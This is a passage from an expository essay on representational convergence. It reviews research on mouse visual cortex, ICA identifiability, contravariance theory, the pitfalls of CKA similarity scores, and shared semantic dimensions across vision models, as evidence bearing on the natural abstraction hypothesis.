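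In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part had finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues then took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the birds and backgrounds with stripes. In the model, 99.1% of the neurons responded most strongly to an image that contained a boundary. For 39.2%, only the spacing of the stripes changed across the best boundary, and for another 38.3% both spacing and orientation changed. Most simulated simple and complex cells responded best to uniform stripes.

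These cells resemble high-low frequency detectors, even though Ding and colleagues searched for any variation that a neuron tolerated, not for this pattern in particular. Their predictive network probably did not simply impose its own features on the results, because real neurons responded to the generated images and a different network design produced similar images. However, the experiment with striped birds took place entirely in the model.

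The match with the artificial detectors is also incomplete. InceptionV1's detectors combine general responses to fine and coarse texture, whereas the mouse cells need a specific pattern on one side. In the preprint *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), Ding and colleagues tested images with interchangeable textures on both sides. The model predicted that these would evoke only 69% of the response to images with one fixed side.

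The general idea was not new to biology either. *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels* (Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer, 2005) discusses earlier recordings from the cat's visual cortex, where cells responded to contours defined by texture-like cues instead of brightness. The discovery in mice was a more specific arrangement within V1.

It is still unknown whether primates have the same arrangement. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues found that the receptive fields of mouse V1 cells differ from the Gabor-like ones of primates. Ding and colleagues became more cautious. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, they suggested that "universal visual representations" govern biological and artificial systems, but in the published paper they say only that the feature may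 be common to both.

I would count the result as a partial success for the test because mice have a feature that closely resembles, but does not exactly match, one described in networks in 2020.

### Do image statistics predict these features too?

Efficient coding can also produce features more complex than edges if it is applied a second time, to the outputs of model complex cells instead of pixels. Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2002) did this in *A Multi-Layer Sparse Coding Network Learns Contour Coding from Natural Images*. They used cells that all had the same preferred frequency and obtained features that respond to contours.

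Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer then used 432 model cells, covering 36 positions, four orientations and three frequencies. They applied ICA to the cells' responses to 50,000 patches from wildlife photographs. The resulting features combined cells that lay along a short, straight contour. Of these features, 59% combined different frequencies more strongly than 99% of the features learned from random noise did. A sharp edge contains many frequencies, so it activates cells tuned to different frequencies together.

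Hosoya and Hyvärinen (2015) later applied a new variant of ICA to simulated complex cells to explain the tuning of neurons in V2, the next visual area after V1 (Hyvärinen, *Publications*).

Curve detectors are only slightly better evidence for shared high-level concepts than edge filters are. The 2005 study did not exactly predict them, because its contours were straight. But the edges along a real contour often turn gradually, so it would not be very surprising if a richer model learned curves. Biologists had also found curve detectors in animals before anyone looked for them in networks.

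High-low frequency detectors are harder to predict. Hyvärinen and colleagues say that their features can hardly find contours defined by texture. Karklin and Lewicki (2003), in *Learning higher-order structures in natural images*, came closer by modeling how the sizes of ICA outputs vary together. In wood grain, for example, filters aligned with the grain tend to have larger outputs, positive or negative, than filters at right angles to it. Their second layer describes these sizes:

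λᵢ = exp(Σ Bᵢⱼvⱼ)

Here λᵢ is the typical size of output i, vⱼ is the activity of second-layer unit j, and B contains the learned weights. If every vⱼ is zero, every λᵢ is 1 and the model reduces to ordinary ICA.

Karklin and Lewicki trained 100 second-layer units on the ten photographs that Olshausen and Field had used. Most of the units contrasted large outputs in one part of the patch with small outputs in another. Karklin and Lewicki attribute this to the many patches that contain a small object against a fairly uniform background. Some units instead contrasted fine patterns with coarse ones across the whole patch.

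A high-low frequency detector has to combine both contrasts. This table simplifies the weights to 1 and −1:

| Unit | Fine, left | Fine, right | Coarse, left | Coarse, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left against right | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fine against coarse | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fine on left, coarse on right | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

No weighted sum of the first two rows gives the third. Matching the "fine" columns requires using the first row alone, which has the wrong signs in the "coarse" columns. The third pattern therefore needs its own unit. Karklin and Lewicki do not report one, although some of their units had no obvious organization.

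Still, the model offers a partial explanation. Blurring the right side of an image removes fine detail there but leaves coarse patterns mostly unchanged. This corresponds to the weights 1, −1, 0, 0, which are the average of the first and third rows, so a unit that contrasts left with right would already respond to a blurred background.

The mouse result counts for less if such cells were likely anyway. The previous section used invented probabilities of 0.40 and 0.02 for an unexpected feature, which gave a likelihood ratio of 20. If image statistics make the cells fairly likely even when brains and networks don't generally form the same features, the second probability might be 0.20, and the ratio would be only 2. Karklin and Lewicki's results make the lower ratio more plausible, though their model did not predict the cells outright.

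A successful prediction would show that the structure of images shapes several stages of processing, not just the first. It would also mean that these features, like edge filters, could arise in a system with no concept of an object.

### From boundaries to objects

A curve detector can respond to the rim of a cup, a wheel or an eyelid. A high-low frequency detector can respond to the change in texture at a bird's outline without distinguishing a bird from a microphone. Later layers of InceptionV1 use curves to detect circles and spirals, and use changes in texture to detect boundaries and then more complex shapes.

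Olah and colleagues also found units in InceptionV1 that respond to dogs' heads. The network first detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately, in two pathways that inhibit each other, and then combines them into units that respond to both. A dog-head detector is much closer to a concept than an edge filter is, but their examples of recurrence across networks include only curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. Dog-head detectors may depend more on the training task than simpler features do. ImageNet requires a network to distinguish more than a hundred kinds of dog, while representing dogs' heads would be much less useful to a network that learns to label places.

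## Does the explanation extend from edges to objects?

Dog-head detectors would recur for the same reason as edge filters only if image statistics also favored one particular code in the later layers. Mathematicians have worked out when statistics can determine a single code, at least for independent component analysis (ICA). The statistics can be enough for one linear layer, but a deep network needs further assumptions.

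### Why linear ICA has one solution

A model is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, except for trivial changes such as order and scale. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with a coin. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, enough flips reveal θ. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is positive. The share of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of flips can distinguish a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.

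Linear ICA is identifiable when the data are a mixture x = As in which A is invertible, the sources s are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. Any linear filters that make the outputs independent must then recover the sources, up to order, sign and scale. This theorem is usually credited to Comon in 1994, although Darmois and Skitovich had proved it in the 1950s.

With two sources and smooth distributions, the proof is short. Suppose that two whitened codes, (s₁, s₂) and (u₁, u₂), both have independent outputs. Whitened codes can differ only by a rotation (or a reflection, which changes nothing important here), so for some angle t:

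s₁ = u₁ cos t + u₂ sin t, and s₂ = −u₁ sin t + u₂ cos t

1. Since s₁ and s₂ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum, g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂).
2. Since u₁ and u₂ are independent too, the same quantity must also equal a function of u₁ plus a function of u₂. Its mixed derivative with respect to u₁ and u₂ is therefore zero.
3. Working out that derivative gives cos t sin t × [g₁″(s₁) − g₂″(s₂)] = 0.
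4. One possibility is that cos t sin t = 0. The angle is then a multiple of 90 degrees, and the codes differ only in order and sign.
5. Otherwise g₁″(s₁) = g₂″(s₂) for every pair of values. Since s₁ and s₂ can vary separately, both sides must be the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, so both sources are Gaussian.

If photographs met these assumptions exactly, any two systems that ran ICA on enough of them would learn the same filters, whatever their purpose. Eichhorn and colleagues found that the outputs of ICA remain dependent, so photographs meet the assumptions only roughly. Still, the theorem shows how a requirement as general as independence can make separate systems learn the same features.

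### Why a deep network has many

A deep network applies a nonlinear function after each layer, so it can compute far more than weighted sums of pixels. The corresponding model is x = f(s), where f can be any smooth, invertible function. Because f is so loosely restricted, independence no longer determines a unique code.

Imagine pictures of a disk that vary in only two ways, the disk's position and its size. Score each from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely and the two scores independent. Position and size are then an independent code for the pictures. A second one takes three steps to build:

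1. Replace each score with the value at the same percentile of a Gaussian distribution. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, and a score of 0.9 becomes 1.28.
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, by taking the sum and the difference of the two values and dividing each by √2. The results are still independent, because a rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of independent Gaussians with equal variance.
3. Turn the results back into percentiles.

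| Position | Size | New code, first number | New code, second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The two new numbers are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, exactly like position and size, and they determine the picture completely. But moving or enlarging the disk changes both of them. Someone with only the pictures and no other assumptions would have no statistical reason to prefer position and size. Other angles give infinitely many more codes. Linear ICA avoids this problem because a linear system cannot perform the first and third steps.

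Darmois published a construction with the same consequence in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized it in 1999. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a version in which every number in one code depends on every number in the other. Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a joint density, including non-Gaussian ones.

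*Natural Abstractions* pointed out that a gear's speed and temperature could be tracked separately or as weighted sums. The disk example makes this difficulty worse, because it remains even when the tracked quantities must be independent. The problem is limited, though, because the two codes for the disk contain the same information, and anyone who knew the three steps could translate between them. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that such a translation exists. Independence doesn't determine which quantities get their own number, and people have a word for size but none for the first number of the new code.

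Disentanglement is the search for codes that separate such factors. Most approaches to it are heuristic, according to *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2023). Locatello and colleagues tested six well-known methods on seven collections of simple images with known factors of variation. Each method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it, but changes the training objective to try to separate the factors. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six settings for each method and collection and 50 random starts per setting.

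The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and Locatello and colleagues found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They also found no evidence that well-separated factors helped models learn later tasks from fewer examples. This is some evidence against the view that learners settle on the human factors because those are the most useful, although the images and tasks may have been too simple for the factors to help much.

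The theorem covers arbitrary data, which real-world data is not. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors naturally. A defender of natural abstractions would say much the same, but would then have to specify what that structure is.

### What time and labels add

Time is one candidate. Suppose the pictures of the disk are frames of a video, in which the disk moves erratically but changes size slowly. Let z₁ and z₂ be its position and size after the first step above, and let r₁ and r₂ be their correlations from one frame to the next. The covariance between the first rotated value in one frame and the second rotated value in the frame before is:

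(r₁ − r₂)/2

If r₁ = 0.2 and r₂ = 0.9, this is −0.35, so the rotated values are dependent across time even though they are independent within each frame. The true position and size are independent at any delay. A learner that requires independence across frames can therefore reject the rotated code.

If the two correlations are equal, the covariance is zero and this test fails. An early proof, by Sprekeler and colleagues in 2014, accordingly assumed that every source had a different pattern of correlation over time, which Hyvärinen and colleagues call unrealistic in many cases. Later theorems drop that assumption but make others:

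| Extra information | Main assumptions | What a learner can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time | The sources are independent of one another at every delay, and each depends strongly enough on its own past, in a non-Gaussian way | Each source, up to order and a stretching or reversal of its scale |
| Known segments of time with different statistics | The sources' distributions, such as their variances, change enough between segments | A function of each source, which in the simplest models is only its square |
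| A class label or other auxiliary variable | The sources are independent once the label is known, and the label changes their distributions in enough different ways | A function of each source, up to order |

Labels help for a similar reason. Suppose some of the disks are labeled "coin", and coins vary less in size than in position. If the variances of z₁ and z₂ among coins are 1 and 0.1, the two rotated values have a covariance of (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45 within that class, so they are no longer independent there.

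Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, put these cases into one framework. The auxiliary variable can be a time index, the recent past or any other available information. A network learns to tell real pairs of data and auxiliary variable from pairs in which the auxiliary variable has been randomized. Doing this well requires learning how the two are related. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* instead restricts the process that mixes the sources, for example by requiring its structure to be sparse, so that no labels are necessary.

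Even the guarantees that use auxiliary variables hold only in the limit of infinite data. They don't indicate how many images a learner would need, as *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes.

The impossibility result applies to unordered, unlabeled pictures, so it doesn't rule out agreement between animals, which see a moving world and can compare what they see with what they hear and touch. A network trained on ImageNet gets only still photographs, but it also gets class labels, which come from people. If the labels make the network's code unique, its agreement with human concepts is partly agreement with the people who labeled the photographs.

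A larger gap is that the theorems assume a world made of independent sources, or of sources that become independent once the label is known. Position and size might be nearly independent, but kinds of object usually aren't, since boats appear with water and dogs with leashes. A proof that a learner will recover the sources also doesn't show that "dog" is one of them.

### Hard tasks and minimal networks

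Networks might also end up alike because few networks can do the task. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024 that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and so the more alike any two solutions will be. They called this the contravariance principle. Yamins and Nayebi turned a version of it into theorems in *Contravariance Theory* (2026).

They call two layers weakly aligned if weighted sums of the units in one, plus constants, reproduce the activity of the other, and strongly aligned if the units themselves match one to one, apart from order and scale. Two weakly aligned layers can contain the same information along different axes.

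Their first theorem shows when weak alignment implies strong alignment. For example, one network might have units z₁ and z₂, and another might have units (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These layers are weakly aligned because each is a rotation of the other. Once the rectifier sets negative values to zero, the first network's responses bend along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, while the second network's bend along the two diagonals. The next layer can only take weighted sums of these responses, which cannot move a bend from one line to another. So if the two networks are also weakly aligned at the next layer, the nonlinearity rules out such a rotation, which independence could not do, and the units must have matched to begin with.

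The argument works only for units that the task uses, meaning that the inputs fall on both sides of the unit's bend and the next layer gives the unit some weight. If solving the task requires at least m such units in a layer of width d, then at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units match. For example, if the task requires 400 units in a layer of 512, at least 78% would match.

According to the second theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at their last compared layer and each earlier layer is minimal, then all the earlier layers are strongly aligned. Roughly, a layer is minimal if each of its units computes a different function. Exceptions exist, but they occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi call this backward spread of alignment zippering, after a pattern that Thobani and colleagues had found in networks similar to AlexNet. Those networks,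 started from different random weights, were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinearity, less aligned after it, and more aligned again at the next layer.

Whether real networks meet these conditions is unsettled:

- Minimality. Large networks have far more weights than they seem to need, but Yamins and Nayebi argue that this doesn't show that their units are redundant. They guess that the required share m/d is often moderate or high, partly because larger models keep improving. They propose measuring it by narrowing or pruning layers, and also leave minimality in brains as an open question.
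- Exact agreement at the end. Real networks agree only approximately, and the error can grow on the way back. Yamins and Nayebi prove a bound for this case, but have not calculated its constants for real architectures. If the error could double at each of five layers, the squared error in the bound would grow by a factor of 1,024.
- Typical weights. The exceptions are rare among all possible weights, but training doesn't choose weights evenly. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it would favor the exceptions.

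Some evidence supports the general idea. Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike, even as their weights became more different.

The theory also predicts that matching should fail in part of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a shared stream of activity, and the theorems imply only weak alignment for that stream. Comparing units one by one there could therefore miss agreement that exists elsewhere in the network.

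Gabor-like filters are one of the main examples Yamins and Nayebi want to explain. If their account is right, edge filters and late features have a common cause, which would make edge filters stronger evidence for shared high-level concepts than they would be if efficient coding explained them. But ICA also learns edge filters with a single layer, and so do networks trained on random labels. Early layers can evidently agree without a shared hard task, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether this mechanism operates in late layers.

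The shared task is the theorems' most restrictive condition when applied to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's claim covers minds with different goals, while these theorems compare two solutions to the same problem. Yamins and Nayebi similarly distinguish their theory from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that networks trained on different tasks in the same world also converge. They describe the support for that hypothesis as mostly empirical. The theorems also do not imply that the matched units would correspond to human concepts, unless the task requires such concepts.

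### Why later stages may favor variable features

Neither set of theorems describes what a brain or network would learn if efficient coding continued past the edge filters. Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014) argue in *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* that efficient coding should follow a different rule there, because the main source of noise is different.

They model a set of channels, each carrying one feature of the image. Noise enters before each channel amplifies its signal and again afterward, and the total output of all the channels is limited. The best amplification depends on which noise dominates:

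- When noise after amplification dominates, a channel should amplify widely varying signals less. This evens out the channels, as whitening does. It suits the eye, where the signals are clear but have to pass through the narrow optic nerve.
- When noise before amplification dominates, a channel should amplify widely varying signals more, because they stand out better from the noise. Hermundstad and colleagues think this suits the cortex.

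The cortex has noisy inputs because it must estimate complex features from small samples. To recognize a texture, for example, it has to estimate how often neighboring points match. Estimating a correlation from 100 independent pairs typically gives an error of about 0.1. If the correlation varies between surfaces with a standard deviation of 0.3, one estimate carries about 1.7 bits of information about the surface (assuming Gaussian distributions). If the standard deviation is 0.03, it carries only about 0.06 bits, and the resources are better used elsewhere.

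Hermundstad and colleagues tested this prediction with photographs from the Okavango Delta in Botswana. They whitened patches of the photographs, turned each patch into equal numbers of black and white pixels, and recorded the patterns in 2 × 2 squares of pixels. They summarized these patterns with nine numbers: four for pairs of pixels, four for groups of three, and one for all four pixels together. The numbers for horizontal and vertical pairs varied most from patch to patch, followed by those for diagonal pairs, the group of four, and finally the groups of three.

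Four people then looked for a strip of artificial texture hidden in random noise, or a strip of noise hidden in texture. Each picture appeared for 120 milliseconds, and each person made 47,520 judgments. The more a statistic varied in the photographs, the more sensitive people were to it. With only an overall scale factor adjusted, the agreement between variation and sensitivity was between 0.987 and 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match.

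The theory predicted a whole pattern of sensitivities from photographs alone, which is strong evidence that efficient coding applies to more than edges. However, the features are still tiny. Hermundstad and colleagues speculate that the same principle might apply to combinations of contours, and so to neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area that responds to shapes and objects, but they did not test this.

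### Efficient coding in eleven layers

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, applied the rule for variable features throughout a deep network. Their network has 11 layers and learned from 10,000 unlabeled ImageNet photographs. Each layer works as follows:

1. Nine fixed filters process every incoming feature map. Eight are Morlet wavelets, striped patterns much like Gabor functions, at eight orientations. The ninth is a blur that keeps coarse structure.
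2. The layer discards the phase of the wavelet responses, so it keeps the strength of a striped pattern but not which stripes are light, and then puts all the responses on a common scale.
3. To learn the channel weights, the layer averages each response over the whole image and finds the principal components of these averages across the 10,000 photographs.
4. The leading components become the new channels. Once they are set, the next layer repeats the process.

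In the first layer, three color channels and nine filters give 27 channels. The middle layers have up to 512, and the last has 256. No layer receives an error signal from the layers after it, so nothing in the training procedure refers to objects.

Principal components failed to produce edge filters from whole image patches in the 1990s, but Passi and colleagues give several reasons for using them here. The wavelets already act as edge filters, and principal components keep the most variable features, as Hermundstad and colleagues recommend for later stages. The components are also a unique best solution, whereas the results of ICA in practice depend on the starting point and the algorithm.

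PCA avoids the ambiguity of nonlinear ICA only because it requires its axes to be perpendicular and ordered by variance. Its unique solution doesn't show that the world is divided along those axes. Principal components even depend on the units of measurement, because measuring one input in larger units reduces its variance relative to the rest.

Early channels in the trained network respond to edges, orientations and colors, and late ones to textures, shapes and some objects. Passi and colleagues tested whether people could recognize what the late channels respond to. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and, for each of the 50 most variable channels in the last layer, kept the 48 photographs with the highest responses and the 48 with the lowest. They split each set into two groups of 24. A participant saw one group and chose which of two other groups it resembled,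 one from the same end of the channel and one from the opposite end. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained with labels on one million images | 0.96 |
| Efficient coding in every layer, 10,000 images | 0.87 |
| Untrained | 0.68 |
| Efficient coding in the last layer only | 0.60 |

Each figure is based on 33 to 38 people. The untrained network did better than chance because its wavelets and layered design already organize images to some extent. The most informative control is in the last row, where finding the most variable directions in the last layer did not help because the earlier layers were random. The recognizable features must therefore come from repeating the procedure layer by layer. People also responded faster to the more variable channels, although the correlation was moderate (0.37).

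### Predicting brain activity

Passi and colleagues also used the networks to predict activity in the human brain. Eight people had viewed thousands of photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. For each layer of a network, they fitted a weighted sum of the layer's responses to the activity at each point in the brain, using about 9,000 photographs, and then measured how well this sum predicted responses to about 1,000 others. They focused on the high-level part of the ventral stream, the pathway that contributes most to recognizing objects.

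With only 1,000 training images, one from each ImageNet category, a network trained by efficient coding predicted brain activity much better than an untrained network. A hybrid network, trained first by efficient coding and then with labels, was more accurate still, but only from about the sixth layer onward. The hybrid also clearly outperformed a network trained only with labels on the same images. With 10,000 images, the hybrid and label-only networks performed about equally well.

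Efficient coding alone may therefore be enough for roughly the first five layers, while labels improve the later ones. Consistent with this, when Passi and colleagues froze up to five layers after efficient coding and trained the rest to recognize objects, accuracy fell only slightly. It fell sharply when they froze the same layers in their random starting state. They conclude that strong classification and brain prediction still require supervision. Concepts such as "dog" would have to form in the later layers, which are the ones that need labels.

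### How far the result reaches

Passi and colleagues' network shows that a simple statistical rule for the channel weights can lead from edges to textures, shapes and some object-like features. This is relevant evidence that the explanation extends beyond the first layer, because Guth and Ménard's experiments had found that any agreement about categories lay in those weights. The network cannot show that one principle produces both the edges and everything after them, because Passi and colleagues supplied the edge filters at the start and used a different rule from Olshausen and Field's for the rest.

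Part of the success may come from averaging each response over the whole image. Suppose the response at each of 100 positions is the sum of a property shared by the whole image, with variance 0.1, and local detail that is independent at every position, with variance 1. Averaging over the positions reduces the variance of the detail to 0.01 but leaves that of the shared property at 0.1, so the principal components will reflect the shared property more than the detail.

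This is close to the redundancy condition for a natural latent, which requires that the same thing can be learned from separate parts of the image. It would help explain why textures do well, since a texture often fills much of a photograph. But it comes from the averaging, a separate design choice from keeping the most variable features.

People also collected ImageNet's photographs to illustrate a list of object categories, and removing the labels doesn't undo that selection. The features that vary most between the photographs may therefore reflect the choice of categories as well as the structure of the world. Training the same network on frames from a camera worn by an animal would be a harder test.

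The accuracy of 0.87 also does not show what the participants recognized. Someone could match two groups of photographs because both contain dogs, brown fur, or a grassy background. A channel with animals at one end of its range and buildings at the other would be easy to match, even if it did not correspond to any single human concept.

More important for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the test compares each network with people, not with other networks. Two networks could both score 0.87 with entirely different sets of channels if people found each set easy to recognize. Passi and colleagues trained hybrid and conventional networks on different random samples of photographs and found similar brain-prediction scores, but similar scores don't require similar channels. All of those networks also had the same fixed wavelets and architecture. Researchers have to compare the features directly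 to find out whether separate systems arrive at the same late features.

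## Do networks agree on objects and concepts when this is measured directly?

Image networks agree on some objects and concepts, but this agreement covers only part of what their late layers represent. The clearest evidence of agreement is that some semantic dimensions, which are axes that group images by object or concept rather than by visual appearance, recur in many separately trained networks. How much agreement a study finds also depends on its measure, and scores on the best-known measure can be high even for networks that have nothing in common.

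### One score for a whole layer

Units in two networks rarely correspond one to one, so researchers often compare which inputs each network represents similarly. If both networks represent two photographs similarly and a third differently, they agree about those photographs, whatever their individual units respond to. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores this agreement from 0 to 1.

Suppose that two networks receive the same n inputs. The table X holds the activity of a layer in the first network, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and Y does the same for a layer in the second. The average of every column is set to zero. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, define linear CKA as:

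CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The table XXᵀ records how similar each pair of inputs is in the first layer, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, treated as lists of numbers. Rotating a layer's activity does not change the score.

A small example shows what the score leaves out. Two layers have one unit each, and both respond to the same four photographs:

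| Layer | Dog on grass | Car on grass | Dog on snow | Car on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Background only | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The CKA between these two layers is 0. A third layer with both units has a CKA of 16/(4 × √32), or about 0.71, with each of the "object only" and "background only" layers. We therefore can't tell from a score of 0.71 whether two networks agree about dogs and cars or about grass and snow.

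### Why the scores can be too high

Unrelated layers usually score above 0. If two layers of d units each contain only independent random numbers, their CKA over n inputs averages about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for layers of 100 units, 0.50 for 1,000 units and 0.89 for 8,000 units. When units far outnumber inputs, random activity gives both similarity tables large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere, so the tables look alike.

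*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyzed this problem and a second one caused by network depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144, so deeper networks can seem more alike even if they share nothing.

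To correct for this, they shuffle the rows of one network, so that its activity for one photograph is paired with the other network's activity for a different one. They then repeat the analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. For instance, with a threshold of 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20.

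Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Part of that evidence was that more capable language models organize captions more like the way vision models organize the matching pictures. Across 204 pairs of models and 1,024 pictures with text, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45.

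A different measure barely changed. It counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of layer width. The correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

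Later work disputes parts of this conclusion. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that the neighbor measure is local and ignores exact distances, and either property could explain why it held up. So they compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. More capable models also shared more of these links, even after the correction, but agreement weakened when the lengths of the links had to match as well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that in one family of language models, last-layer CKA still rises with model size after subtracting the average chance score. Compressing every model to 128 dimensions hardly changed this trend, which suggests that width alone doesn't cause it.

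These disagreements are about how the networks arrange their inputs. None of the measures identifies what the arrangement is based on.

### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, split each network's similarities into parts and examined what each part was about. They compared 162 vision models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. Some were trained to classify photographs, some to match photographs with captions, and some without labels. The test images were 22,248 photographs of everyday objects from the THINGS collection, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object.

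The analysis has four steps:

1. Run every photograph through a network and record the activity of the penultimate layer, the last one before the output.
2. Calculate the similarity of each pair of photographs as exp(−D²/(2σ²)), where D is the distance between their activities and σ is a scale chosen for each network. Identical activities have a similarity of 1, and very different ones a similarity near 0.
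3. Find a table W with 22,248 rows, 50 columns and no negative entries, such that WWᵀ reproduces the similarities as closely as possible. Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph belongs to it.
4. Pair the 50 dimensions of each network one to one with those of every other network, choosing the pairing with the most agreement overall.

Each dimension is a list of numbers, one for each of the same 22,248 photographs, so Mahner and colleagues could compare dimensions directly, no matter how different the networks' units were. They measured agreement by the squared cosine between two lists. For example, suppose one network's dimension has the values 1, 1, 0 and 0 for photographs of a dog, a wolf, a car and a truck, and another network's has the values 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The squared cosine is 1.5²/(2 × 1.25) = 0.9.

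Unrelated lists without negative entries still overlap somewhat, so Mahner and colleagues shuffled the photographs to find the chance level and corrected for it much as Gröger and colleagues do. A dimension's universality is its average corrected agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks.

These scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. In practice, no dimension can score 1, because the third step gives slightly different dimensions each time it runs, even on the same network. The median agreement between such runs was 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of this ceiling. Mahner and colleagues expect that retraining the network from scratch would lower the ceiling further, in which case 64% is an underestimate. But the average dimension scored only 0.196, or 23% of the ceiling. Each score is also an average across networks, so 0.54 could mean an excellent match in about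 half of them or a moderate match in all of them.

Three controls tested whether the agreement came from training:

| Source of the dimensions | Mean universality, scored against the trained networks |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.030 |
| Principal components of the pixels | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | 0.047 |
| Trained networks | 0.196 |

Untrained networks scored near the floor, so the dimensions that trained networks share must come largely from learning. But when Mahner and colleagues scored the untrained networks against one another, the average was 0.223, about as high as for trained networks. Random weights can evidently produce similar dimensions when the networks have related designs and process the same photographs, though these dimensions are mostly different from the ones that trained networks share. As with edge filters, recurrence alone does not show that something is a shared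 concept, even in a late layer.

### What the shared dimensions represent

To find out what the dimensions were about, Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs with the highest values on a dimension, using at most one from each kind of object. The 432 participants whose answers counted decided whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. Together they labeled 1,059 dimensions chosen to represent all 8,100.

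Of the least universal dimensions, 78% had no recognizable theme, compared with 4% of the most universal. Most of the latter (80%) reflected a concept, either alone or together with a visual appearance. The share of purely visual dimensions was about the same at every level of universality. A dimension for prepared foods had a universality score of 0.30, one for plants in mostly green outdoor scenes scored 0.29, and one for round, dial-like objects scored 0.15.

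The labels were noisy, since a typical participant agreed with the majority only 67% of the time. But a test without human raters gave the same result. Mahner and colleagues measured how well they could predict each dimension from the meanings of the objects' names. The more predictable a dimension was, the more universal it tended to be, with a correlation of 0.62 or 0.68 depending on how they represented meaning. Predictability from brightness, edges, color and similar image statistics had no such relationship with universality. The image properties that matter most to the first layer are therefore almost no help in predicting which dimensions late layers share.

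Comparing photographs of the same kind of object provides another test. A dimension that represents dogs should have similar values for all 12 photographs of dogs, while one that represents green backgrounds should vary among them. In the most universal tenth of the dimensions, about 78% of the variance was between kinds of object, while in the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object.

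Late layers could be semantic simply because they are close to the output, so Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier depths. They compared each depth only with the same depth in other networks:

| Depth | Mean universality | Rank correlation between universality and semantic content |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.377 | 0.26 |
| Middle | 0.349 | 0.31 |
| Late | 0.243 | 0.48 |
| Penultimate | 0.196 | 0.61 |

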